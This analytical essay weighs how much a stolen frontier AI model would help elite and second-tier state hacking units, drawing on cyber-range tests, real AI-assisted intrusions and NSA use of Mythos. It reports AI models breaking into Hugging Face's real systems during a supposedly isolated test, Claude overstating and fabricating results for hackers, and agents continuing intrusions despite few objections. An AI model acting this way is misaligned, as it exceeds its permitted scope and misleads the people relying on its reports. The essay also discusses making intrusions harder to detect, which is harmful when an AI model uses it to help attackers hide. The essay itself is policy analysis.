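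OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

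Besides following known methods, the two models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

The range was still easier than a well-run company's network. No person or AI system responded to alerts. AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections because they didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest patches. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected services more directly than AISI intended. These weaknesses make it hard to predict how the two models would do against a real target, but they don't explain the improvement, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range.

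Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* offers similar evidence. On CyScenarioBench, the firm's test of multi-stage attacks, the average success rate rose from 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Irregular also tested the models on challenges that use real systems with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of those the firm rates as hard, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any at the highest difficulty level.

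AISI has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI models, so how an open-weight model would do is a guess. GLM-5.3 would probably fail, because it was roughly level with GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws and open-weight models have tended to do worse on long attacks than on short tasks. If that guess is right, a state that stole GPT-6 Astra would gain a model that can take over a hardened network without human help, which no model it can currently download can do. That would be a larger gain than results on The Last Ones suggest.

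The consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on a live network and graded them using the network's logs. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that Anthropic's Mythos scored 80 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46. Kimi K3 scored 38 and GLM-5.2 scored 37, slightly more than the closed Claude Opus 4.8. In the harder of two tests, the models started without an employee's login, and only Mythos took over the network.

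But the software around a model affected results enough to change the ranking. Claude Sonnet 5 had ranked 15th with a score of 13 before Booz Allen paired it with a cheap extra program. A state that wrote good software of this kind could therefore get some of a stolen model's apparent advantage from an open-weight model, though the same software might also improve the stolen model.

Frontier models have also broken into real companies without anyone intending it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in what the company thought was an isolated test, had reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, they obtained login details and found a previously unknown flaw on the way. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that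 models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. These incidents are good evidence that such models can get into important networks, but none of the models had to stay inside for months, so the evidence about espionage is weak.

### Attacks on real targets

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese hacking campaign, which it disclosed that November. It was the first publicly reported case of espionage in which an AI model did most of the work. The hackers used Claude, connected to mostly open-source tools, against about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, including finding and exploiting flaws, moving through networks and sorting stolen data, while people stepped in at a few decision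 points.

Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes fabricated results, including login details that didn't work. The hackers therefore had to check its results, which limits how much labour a model saves. If a model reports ten successes and three are false, someone has to test all ten, and on a real network each test is another action that a defender might see. A newer stolen model might produce fewer false results, but the published range results don't measure how often a model misreports its work, because the grading program checks only whether the model reached the goal.

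By autumn 2026, attackers could do similar work with models that anyone can download. The attackers who breached the South Korean banks used Artex, a free Chinese program in which several AI agents test a network's security together. In *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), the US security company CrowdStrike reported that it had found some of the campaign's infrastructure and confirmed that the campaign had led to data theft.

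The attacker ran Artex on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike also found the attacker had used GLM-5.3 and the closed model Grok 4.6 in separate sessions. The attacker therefore had access to GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight cyber model of the time, but still gave much of the job to the cheaper DeepSeek model.

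*AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026) reported that South Korea's financial regulator had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed personal records by October 14. The regulator also reviewed 555 firms and found security deficiencies at 130, so the attacker may have had many easy targets.

This was probably not a state operation. CrowdStrike described a possible Chinese-speaking attacker who wanted money, and identified a possible suspect in Guangdong but could not confirm the link (Stanciuc, 2026, *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*). The case is useful mainly as evidence about the baseline. If a criminal can take data from major banks with free software and a cheap model, a state service can do so without stealing a frontier model.

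State espionage with the same tool came to light within weeks. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a China-linked group that targeted more than 200 organisations and used Artex with DeepSeek and another commercial model. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) adds that a single control server attacked targets in at least 14 countries over 11 days. CrowdStrike found extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, a likely one at a third, and another at an interior ministry in the Middle East. No government or victim had confirmed these findings when CrowdStrike published its account.

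The group reached foreign ministries, which are serious intelligence targets, without a stolen model. Artex is also the tool suspected in the CIA and FBI breaches. Whether a target has neglected its security may matter more than which model the attacker uses, and many important targets have neglected theirs.

The NCSC reached a similar view in November. It reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, and attributed it largely to free hacking frameworks used with either cheap open models or commercial access bought from illegal resellers. But according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. This fits the range results. Open-weight models are good enough for neglected networks, so a stolen model's extra skill would matter most against hardened ones, but no public case yet shows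 what it can do there.

### Scale and stealth

AI has clearly helped attackers do more. The Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 saw Chinese state-affiliated groups more than double their volume of attacks after they started using DeepSeek and other open models for target research and malware development, according to Kang Lee's *Dark models* (2026). In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), NCSC also expects AI to let attackers work faster, more efficiently and at larger scale, without changing their goals much.

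But states could work at scale before they had these models. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized the web domains behind QScan, a scanning system that a Chinese contractor had run since 2018. The contractor's clients included the Ministry of State Security and the Chinese military. QScan scanned automatically from a network of machines, using ordinary software. A stolen model would add less to this early stage, which states have already automated, than to the later work that still takes skilled people.

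There is much less evidence that AI has made attackers harder to detect. In March 2026 the NCSC found that the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company, whereas the best models 18 months earlier had made almost no progress. A full attempt cost about £65. The NCSC also noted that the attacks tended to set off many alerts and were fairly easy to detect.

A better model could reduce the noise by needing fewer actions. Suppose that each action on a network has a 1 per cent chance of getting the attacker caught. The chance of staying unseen through n actions is

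0.99^n

which comes to 13 per cent for 200 actions and 37 per cent for 100. A model that reaches the same goal in half as many actions would nearly triple the attacker's chance of staying hidden, even if it made no effort to be quiet. GPT-6.2 Astra took about a third as long as GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy, so newer models may well be moving in this direction, although a shorter run does not necessarily set off fewer alerts.

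The same model could also multiply the noise, because it makes each attack cheaper and so tempts its owner to attack more targets.

| Invented example | Targets | Chance of detection | Detected | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 10 | 40% | 4 | 6 |
| Better model | 50 | 20% | 10 | 40 |

In this example, defenders would catch more than twice as many intrusions as before but miss almost seven times as many. They might conclude from their records that AI attacks were still easy to detect. Public reports have the same bias, since they cover only attacks that someone detected.

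Whether a stolen model made a state's intrusions easier or harder to detect would depend largely on the state's goals. An intelligence service that collects whatever it can from hundreds of organisations can tolerate losing some of its intrusions. A unit ordered to watch one ministry for three years would probably run the model slowly and have people approve the risky steps, because it could not risk losing its access.

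The state groups seen using AI so far have mostly prioritized scale, and some were careless. In CrowdStrike's espionage case, the group's control server at times exposed its tools, its target files and records of what its AI agents had done. A more capable model might not have prevented this, because people may have made the mistake when they set up the server.

Victims can be slow to notice even a noisy attack. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that officials knew of at least seven affected institutions on October 6. By October 14, they knew of 16. Either the attacks continued after the first ones were discovered, or several firms had missed them. A noisy model is a serious handicap to attackers only when the target watches its network closely.

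Zero Energy is the best test so far of a model against automatic defences, and those defences did not stop the two best models. It leaves out the people who would investigate a strange login. AISI said in April that it planned to test models against active monitoring and real-time responses. Those tests would show more about a stolen model's value for long espionage operations than further scores on undefended ranges.

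### What defenders would no longer see

Anthropic could report the 2025 campaign because the hackers were using its service. It could see their requests, close their accounts, warn victims and tell the authorities. If the group had run a stolen copy of Claude on its own machines, Anthropic could have done none of this, and the outside world might know only that someone had broken into a few organisations.

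Kang Lee, of the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that attacks using Chinese models are harder to trace and stop because the companies behind the models don't report criminal use as Anthropic and OpenAI do. His example is an intrusion into Taiwanese government systems in July 2026. Over four days, up to eight AI agents mapped 21 systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli firm Dream studied the attack in detail but could not determine which model the attackers had used.

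The example also shows that defenders have already lost much of this visibility. American developers can't see what a Chinese hacking unit does with DeepSeek or GLM-5.3 on its own machines, just as they couldn't if it ran a stolen model there. A stolen copy would therefore give such a unit no additional privacy.

At present, a state can use a leading closed model through an account and risk exposure, or use a weaker model in private. If it stole the leading model's weights, it could use that model in private. It could also train the model to set off fewer alerts, as it already can with open-weight models.

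Developers' monitoring has never caught everything. The 2025 group had broken into some of its targets despite being monitored, and illegal resellers can hide who is really sending the requests. Defenders can also learn much without a developer's help. CrowdStrike recovered the agents' records from an exposed server, and Dream could reconstruct much of the Taiwan attack without knowing which model was used. But defenders usually make these discoveries after an attack has begun, and partly because the attackers made mistakes, while a developer can sometimes see a campaign when the hackers are still choosing their targets.

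## The argument that elite state units gain little

Many analysts think AI adds little for the best state hackers, who can already do most of what it offers, and more for those a level below. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that mid-tier actors gain the most, and that Russian and Chinese spies have used AI only to refine capabilities they already had. If that is right about AI in general, a stolen model should help elite units even less, because it adds only what the free models lack.

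### The British ratings

Official assessments support this view less than one might expect. The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, from January 2024, sorted attackers into three classes and forecast how much AI would help each over two years. Its ratings, from lowest to highest, are "minimal uplift", "moderate uplift", "uplift" and "significant uplift".

| Attacker | Reconnaissance | Social engineering, phishing, passwords | Tools (malware, exploits) | Lateral movement | Exfiltration |
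|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly capable states | Moderate uplift | Uplift | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Uplift |
| Capable states, companies selling to states, organised crime | Moderate uplift | Uplift | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | Uplift |
| Less-skilled hackers-for-hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists | Uplift | Significant uplift (from low base) | Moderate uplift (from low base) | No uplift | Uplift |

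The two classes that include states have the same ratings for four of the five kinds of work. They differ only on tools, where the highly capable states are rated higher. On the scale that British intelligence analysts use, a "realistic possibility" means roughly 40 to 50 per cent. The NCSC thought that only these states might have enough malware to train a model to write new malware that evades security filters. The table suggests that novices gain more than professionals in some kinds of work, but even second-tier state services are not novices.

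NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, from May 2025, puts more emphasis on gains for elite attackers, though it has no such table. It says that in the near term only highly capable states could harness AI's "full potential" in advanced operations. It also expects AI to help skilled attackers find and exploit zero-days if they can adapt a model or build their own.

The NCSC's reason was that advanced uses of AI took money, good training data and expertise. A thief gets the results of someone else's money, data and expertise, so theft might help a weaker service catch up. The NCSC had already acknowledged in its 2024 assessment that these advantages could matter less as better models spread.

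Both assessments are now out of date. The first covered a two-year period that has ended, and it assumed no major breakthrough in AI. The second judged fully automated advanced attacks unlikely by 2027, but in 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardened test network in all 12 of its runs. Neither assessment compared a stolen model with a free one, and neither did Murray and colleagues, who found that AI did not consistently favour either high-skill or low-skill attackers.

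The argument about elite units therefore has to stand on its own reasoning, which comes down to four claims:

- Elite units already write or buy enough exploits.
- No model is better than their best people.
- Their output depends on things a model does not supply, such as access to the target, secrecy, approvals, analysts and languages.
- Domestic and open-weight models cover most of what remains.

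### Do they have enough exploits?

Rob Joyce, who ran the main hacking unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA), said in a 2016 talk that states use zero-days less than people think, and that persistence and focus will get them into most large networks without one. The Chinese operation that Microsoft named Volt Typhoon fits this description. US agencies reported in 2024 that its hackers had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years, relying heavily on administrative tools already on the machines. A larger stock of exploits would probably have made little difference to them.

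But exploits don't last forever. RAND's 2017 study found that a zero-day exploit and the flaw behind it survived for 6.9 years on average. In the long run,

stock = exploits added per year × average life in years

A unit that adds ten exploits a year and keeps each for seven years has a stock of about 70. If defenders using AI cut the average life to two years, adding ten a year would maintain a stock of only 20, and the unit would have to add 35 a year to stay at 70. The two-year figure is invented, but it illustrates how a unit with plenty of exploits could soon run short.

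Steve Blank, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, predicts in The Cipher Brief that defenders using models like Mythos will find and patch zero-days that states have held for years. He also asserts that several of the flaws Mythos found were states' own exploits, which an outsider can hardly check, but his prediction doesn't depend on that. Mozilla credited Mythos Preview with 271 of the Firefox flaws it fixed in a single month, and any state that had been keeping one of those flaws lost it.

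If Blank is right, frontier AI harms elite units whether or not they steal it. That harm would lower the baseline V(B), so a theft would be worth more to them. A unit that had relied on its stock of old exploits would need new ones quickly, and the best closed models are good at producing them. A stolen model would help less with software that defenders had already searched using the same model.

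### Are their best people better than a model?

In early 2026 it was easy to argue that elite state units would gain little from a stolen model. *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that in the NCSC's March tests, models did much worse at reverse engineering (working out how a program works from the finished product) and struggled when managing several processes at once. Elite units routinely do both kinds of work.

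The first weakness has since shrunk, at least in OpenAI's models. GPT-6 Sol found 116 flaws in the test on Windows components without source code. But GPT-6 Astra solved none of Irregular's challenges at the highest difficulty level. Nobody has published a comparison between a frontier model and an elite unit's best staff on the same targets, so the claim may still be true.

A model that only equals good exploit developers would still be valuable, because there are so few of them. At RAND's median of 22 days per exploit, ten developers who did nothing else could write about 165 a year. To double that, a state unit would need to hire ten more people of the same ability, and private companies want to hire them too. It can start another copy of a model as soon as it has the computing power. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the US policy institute IAPS, adds that a sophisticated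 exploit can take a person days or weeks, while researchers have produced some in hours with models older than Mythos.

A model could help even if it could write only the easier exploits. Suppose the developers spend half their time on these. If a model wrote these instead, the developers could do twice as much of the hard work that only they can do.

An elite unit could already hand some of this work to GLM-5.3. The leading closed models finish nearly three times as many browser exploits in tests, so stealing one would let the unit hand over harder jobs. The gain would be largest for a unit whose developers have a backlog of such jobs.

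### Does a model supply what operations lack?

In *No Shortcuts* (2022), the political scientist Max Smeets explains why many states have set up military cyber commands but few have carried out significant operations. He lists five things a cyber force needs and considers people the most important. The last column applies his list to a stolen model, which he wasn't writing about.

| What a cyber force needs | What it includes | What a stolen model could supply |
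|---|---|---|
| People | Developers and operators, but also analysts, linguists, lawyers and managers | Much of the technical work, translation and reading, but not the authority to decide |
| Exploits | Programs that take advantage of known or unknown flaws | A large part |
| Tools | Software for controlling and searching machines after a break-in | A large part |
| Infrastructure | Servers for running operations and test networks for rehearsing them | Little, and the model needs computers of its own |
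| Organisation | Command, division of work and cooperation with other agencies | Almost nothing |

An elite unit already has all five, so the question is which of them holds it back.

A lack of infrastructure has held back even American spy agencies. *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reported in May that the agencies lacked the Nvidia chips they needed to run the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks. Those networks never connect to the public internet, so the agencies couldn't rent capacity from an ordinary data centre. The White House had approved a $9 billion request for chips, but Congress still had to approve it.

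China might have more trouble because the United States bars exports of that generation of chips to it. But Mythos could also run on older chips. A unit that already runs Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers in its weights), must have powerful machines. A chip shortage would be more likely to limit how many copies of a stolen model the unit could run than to make the theft useless.

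The need for approval also limits elite state units. In October 2012 President Obama signed a classified order that required several steps, including high-level White House meetings, before US Cyber Command could attack. Military officials complained that approval was almost impossible to get because the outcomes were so uncertain, according to the Center for Public Integrity, a US investigative newsroom. A better model would not have shortened those meetings, although more predictable attacks might have made approval easier to get. President Trump replaced the order with looser rules in 2018, so a government that wants more operations can remove some of this limit itself. Much less is publicly known about how Russian and Chinese units get approval.

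State hackers also have to choose their targets. Before US military operators could take over the accounts of the Islamic State's media network in 2016, somebody had to work out who its members were and which accounts belonged to them. According to WNYC's *How The U.S. Hacked ISIS*, the target list filled a sheet of paper three feet by seven on the wall. Each number on it stood for one member of the media operation, with that person's accounts and internet addresses.

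The argument is weakest here, because a model can do a lot of that work. It can translate messages, match accounts to people and read through stolen files. In 2024 the NCSC rated AI's effect on exfiltration by highly capable states as "uplift", higher than its rating for reconnaissance, because AI could quickly pick out what was valuable. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA's cybersecurity chief expects AI to make tasks that now take days or weeks "much faster". Army Cyber Command has mapped out a defensive team of AI agents, including analysts (Lawrence, 2026, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*).

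An invented example shows how much depends on this. Suppose that an operation takes 1,000 days of staff time:

| Work | Staff days now | Model helps with exploits and tools only | Model also helps with research and reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits and tools | 200 | 20 | 20 |
| Researching the target, translating, reading what comes back | 500 | 500 | 100 |
| Planning, approvals and checks | 300 | 300 | 300 |
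| Total | 1,000 | 820 | 420 |
| Operations with the same staff | 1 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

People who expect little uplift have in mind a model that speeds up only exploit work. Making that work ten times faster raises output by only about a fifth. If the model also cuts the time spent on reading and research to a fifth, output more than doubles. Planning and approvals then take up most of the time, and unless they get faster too, the same staff could never run more than about 3.3 times as many operations as before.

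But open-weight models can also translate and summarise. In late 2026 they were only two to three months behind frontier models in general ability, and a slightly weaker model is often good enough for reading intercepted emails. So AI probably does ease elite units' shortage of analysts and linguists, but a stolen model would add little to the help they can get from open-weight models for free.

Secrecy is harder to automate. Lennart Maschmeyer, who studies cyber conflict, argued in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that hackers usually have to trade off speed, intensity and control against one another. Intensity is the size of the effect, and control is the ability to cause only the intended effect. Much of his evidence comes from Russian operations in Ukraine. The hackers who cut off electricity there in December 2015 had prepared for more than a year, and the power came back within hours.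 NotPetya, the destructive program that Russian military hackers released in 2017, spread quickly and did enormous damage, but the hackers could not contain it, and it also hit companies in Russia.

A model makes hackers faster, but they may lose control if they let it work alone. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports Moonshot's warning, in its release notes, that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions when its instructions are ambiguous. OpenAI models got into the systems of Hugging Face, a real company that nobody had told them to attack. In an espionage operation, one mistake like that could reveal years of work. An elite unit that kept people in charge of each risky step would lose much of the extra speed.

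Even under Maschmeyer's trade-off, a more reliable model is more useful, because it makes fewer mistakes at the same speed and so lets the unit work faster without taking more risk. Closed models seem more reliable on long attacks. The unit would still have to test the stolen model on a network of its own to learn how often it does something it shouldn't.

State hacking has some needs that no model can meet. Stuxnet's operators had to use people and portable devices to get the code into Natanz, and only a government can decide whether spying on an ally is worth the embarrassment. Even the NSA, which is adopting AI quickly, expects to keep some human checks. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) quotes the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, as saying in August that using AI lawfully "will always require that human to double-, triple-check."

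### Do the available models cover the rest?

Russian hackers have already used free models. One of CSIS's examples is LAMEHUG, malware from Fancy Bear, a hacking group in Russian military intelligence. Ukraine's computer emergency team reported in 2025 that the program got its commands from Qwen, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Alibaba. Fancy Bear has its own developers but evidently found a free foreign model good enough to generate those commands.

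But LAMEHUG needed only simple commands, and free models are weaker at harder work. *Sovereign by necessity?* divides the world into two "producer states", the United States and China, and the countries that depend on them. The two control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. Russia is one of the dependent countries, so its elite units have no strong domestic developer that could give them early access to a model or train one for their work.

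A Chinese unit might have both. The claim that available models cover most of the gap is fairly strong for such a unit, although nobody outside China knows how much help the companies give. Even then, the best closed models were ahead at finishing browser exploits and finding flaws in Windows. A Russian elite unit is closer in this respect to a second-tier service than to a Chinese elite unit, because it depends on the same freely downloadable models as the second-tier service.

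Chinese companies' behaviour also suggests that their models lacked some of Claude's abilities. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities* cites Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold some 16 million exchanges with Claude. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges focused on skills including coding and working through long tasks. The companies wanted to build commercial products, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what hackers need. They also trained on Claude's answers, so their models have since gained some of the missing abilities.

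### The NSA and Mythos

The NSA has expert staff, its own exploits and tools, and a long record of difficult operations, which is everything the argument assumes an elite unit has. It has also spent much of 2026 trying to use a frontier model.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, although the Defense Department, which oversees the agency, had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It was unclear how the NSA was using the model, but most other organisations with access were scanning their own systems. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* says the NSA also started by scanning its own systems, then looked for vulnerabilities in Microsoft systems, and later began exploring offensive operations.

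In June the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for such operations. Two people familiar with the arrangement said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries like China or Iran. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*, says it was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations or only adapted the model. In August the New York Times, as cited by Defense One, still described the use as experimental. The NSA was testing the defences of US military networks and seeing how well Mythos could identify weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

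Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems "not in weeks, but in hours". A US official later told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood, so the claim is unreliable. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) describes the work as a red-team exercise, in which authorised testers attack an organisation's own networks to find weaknesses. Such testers may start with access and knowledge that a foreign attacker would have to obtain first.

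An agency's decision to adopt a model does not prove that the model helps it hack. Much of the reported use was defensive, and large agencies try many things that they later drop. The NSA's choice of Mythos is also weak evidence of how much better it was than the next best model. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that a chip shortage kept the newest ChatGPT off the agency's classified networks, and that the White House let the agency keep using Anthropic's model to get around the shortage. So the NSA may have been choosing between Mythos and much older models.

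Still, the government accepted political damage to keep Mythos available, and the NSA's Kosiba said in August, "We want access to all the models." *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026) reports that US Cyber Command's budget request for using AI in cyber operations rose from $5 million to $138 million in a year, though the budget documents stress processing data and responding to threats more than attacking. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief data scientist, also says the intelligence agencies need the best available models. Officials who ask for money and access have reasons to emphasise the need, but it is hard to believe they would make this much effort for a tool they expect to add almost nothing.

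Around 2019, Ben Buchanan, who later advised the Biden White House on AI, examined the steps of an operation that Joyce had described in his 2016 talk and concluded that AI could in theory help with each one. He told ChinaTalk that Mythos makes this conclusion "far more robust". Both sides can therefore cite Joyce's talk. States may need few zero-days, as he said, but they also have to study a network, move through it and collect what they came for, and a model might help with any of that.

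Buchanan's point and the NSA's conduct both count against the broad claim that elite units gain little from AI. They are weaker evidence that a stolen model would help such units, because the NSA had legitimate access and help from the developer's engineers, while a thief would have to adapt the model alone. An American agency may also be unwilling to use Chinese open-weight models, so Mythos could help it more than it would help a Russian unit that already runs GLM-5.3.

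A thief would have one advantage over an authorized user, though, because nobody could withdraw a stolen copy. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June when the US government restricted exports of the model.

### What would make the conclusion true

The conclusion doesn't require all four claims. If a unit's existing models can already do everything it would use the stolen one for, the stolen model would add almost nothing, even if the unit is short of exploits or staff. A Chinese unit with early access to strong domestic models is the closest to this situation. As of late 2026, even that unit would probably gain something in building browser exploits and attacking hardened networks, unless China's private models are much better than its published ones.

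A unit with weaker models could also gain little from a stolen one if more break-ins would bring it no more useful intelligence. Its analysts would have to be fully occupied with what they already collect, or its government unwilling to approve more operations. The stolen model would also have to be little better than free ones at easing that constraint. Outsiders can rarely check this, because intelligence services do not publish their backlogs.

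A unit with a full stock of exploits could still gain from a stolen model, because the model could help after the unit has broken into a network. A unit whose best people are better than any model could also gain, unless it has so many of them that their time is no longer scarce.

Whether elite units gain "little" also depends on which targets they reach. A unit that goes from 20 successful operations a year to 22 has gained only 10 per cent. But if the extra two are against a foreign leader's office and a weapons laboratory that the unit had failed to enter for years, its government would probably consider the theft of the model a great success.

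## The argument that second-tier services gain more

Analysts who expect elite units to gain little often expect weaker services to gain a lot, because a model could do work for which those services have no experts. For this to be true of a stolen model, five premises must hold. The first four determine how much a copy would help the service: skill is its main shortage, the model can supply that skill to operators who are not experts, the service can run the model, and it does not already get the same help from open-weight models. The fifth is that the service can obtain the weights.

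### What these services lack

Iranian hackers' reliance on known flaws may mean that they can't find new ones, or only that they don't need to, because so many of their targets fail to install patches. The attack on Saudi Aramco, for example, did great damage, and nobody has shown that it used a zero-day. A model that writes exploits would help a service that can't find new flaws far more than one that doesn't need them.

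Even a service that does lack skill probably lacks other things too. Of the five things that Smeets says a cyber force needs, a stolen model supplies little infrastructure and almost no organisation. Suppose that the technical work in an operation succeeds with probability s, and that everything else, such as picking the right target and keeping the operation secret, succeeds with probability r. If the two are independent, the operation succeeds with probability

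s × r

| Invented example | Technical work, before and after | Everything else | Whole operation, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite unit | 60%, then 80% | 90% | 54%, then 72% |
| Second-tier service | 20%, then 60% | 30% | 6%, then 18% |

The second-tier service triples its success rate, but the elite unit still gains more, with 18 extra successes per hundred attempts against 12. If the second-tier service could raise its success rate on everything else to 60 per cent, the same model would give it 24 extra successes.

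Well-run services that lack exploit developers are therefore best placed to gain. Some governments bought Pegasus, phone spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group, because they had targets and analysts but could not build the exploits themselves. A model that could build them would make such a government less dependent on a supplier. But phones are among the hardest targets, and none of the main public exploit tests measures a complete attack on one.

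### Hackers without much skill

The best evidence that a model can make up for missing skill comes from people caught using commercial models. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It concludes that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced state operations and individuals. Otto (2026) summarized this finding in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* as AI having removed the skill advantage of state hackers.

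| Who used Claude | What they did |
|---|---|
| One French-speaking hacktivist | Got into at least 14 of 42 targets, mostly in European politics and media, in a month of work on stolen access keys |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Targeted about 50 organisations and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month |
| Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | Took login tokens for more than 40 organisations' cloud systems in about 34 hours |
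| A Russian operation linked to the group Midnight Blizzard | Targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and Europe |

The students are probably the best guide to what a second-tier service could do. They were studying computing, and one had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. Most governments can recruit people with that much training. Running Claude day and night, the group found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product and confirmed them in its own laboratory.

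The Russian case supports the argument less. Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for the foreign intelligence hackers behind SolarWinds, so an elite unit seems to have adopted the same tools. Its AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever they saw that a security product had detected it, which saved its developers work. If elite and weaker hackers both work faster now, the weaker ones have not necessarily caught up.

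Anthropic goes further and argues that intent now distinguishes state hackers from criminals more than sophistication does, but its cases don't quite support that. It chose its most notable cases and says they are not typical. *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns* (Riley, 2026) points out that stolen credentials and unpatched devices appear throughout. Apart from the students' zero-days, the cases mostly show people doing a much larger amount of ordinary hacking than they could have done alone. They don't show a weak group matching an elite unit against a target that watches its network closely.

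A hacker described in June 2026 had less training than the students. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* is based on more than 1,000 sessions in which he directed coding agents, mostly Anthropic's but also OpenAI's. He gave vague instructions, and the agents looked for likely flaws, wrote exploit code and collected data. The logs document breaches of at least 14 companies. The models raised only ten policy objections across all the sessions, and most of the objections didn't stop him for long.

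The attacker was careless, though. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that he asked Claude to help edit a CV containing his full name and location, and later revealed his home internet address to it. The analysts could read his sessions only because he had put the agents on someone else's server and the owner noticed. Nothing in the logs confirms that he made any money.

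Claude supplied much of the technical skill he lacked but did not make him discreet. Indiscretion would be a serious weakness in a unit that has to spy on a ministry for years, but it would matter less to North Korea, which keeps stealing cryptocurrency even though the FBI publicly blames it. A model can therefore replace more of the missing expertise in theft and sabotage than in long-term espionage.

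Using AI agents well is also becoming a distinct skill. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk hackers now stood out from low-risk ones by "orchestration", the ability to organise AI agents into a working operation, rather than by technical skill. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint said in June that the skill needed to use AI at scale "has not caught up with the desire to do so". Free frameworks such as Artex now do some of this organising, so the shortage of this skill has probably eased since.

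A service without experts also has trouble telling when a model is wrong. The Chinese hackers Anthropic caught in 2025 had to check Claude's results because it sometimes made them up. An expert can often spot a false result by reading it, while a novice may have to try it on the target. A more reliable model would therefore save a novice more trouble than it would save an expert, which is one reason to expect a second-tier service to value a better model highly.

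The hackers in Anthropic's report used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, not the company's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Their cases are therefore good evidence that AI can make up for missing skill, but they provide little evidence that anyone has to steal a frontier model to get that benefit.

### The hardware

A stolen model is useless to a service that can't run it. Developers don't disclose the sizes of their closed models, but Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models, gives an idea of what a thief might need. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its developer, Moonshot, stores most of them at 4 bits each. The memory needed for a model's weights is

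bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

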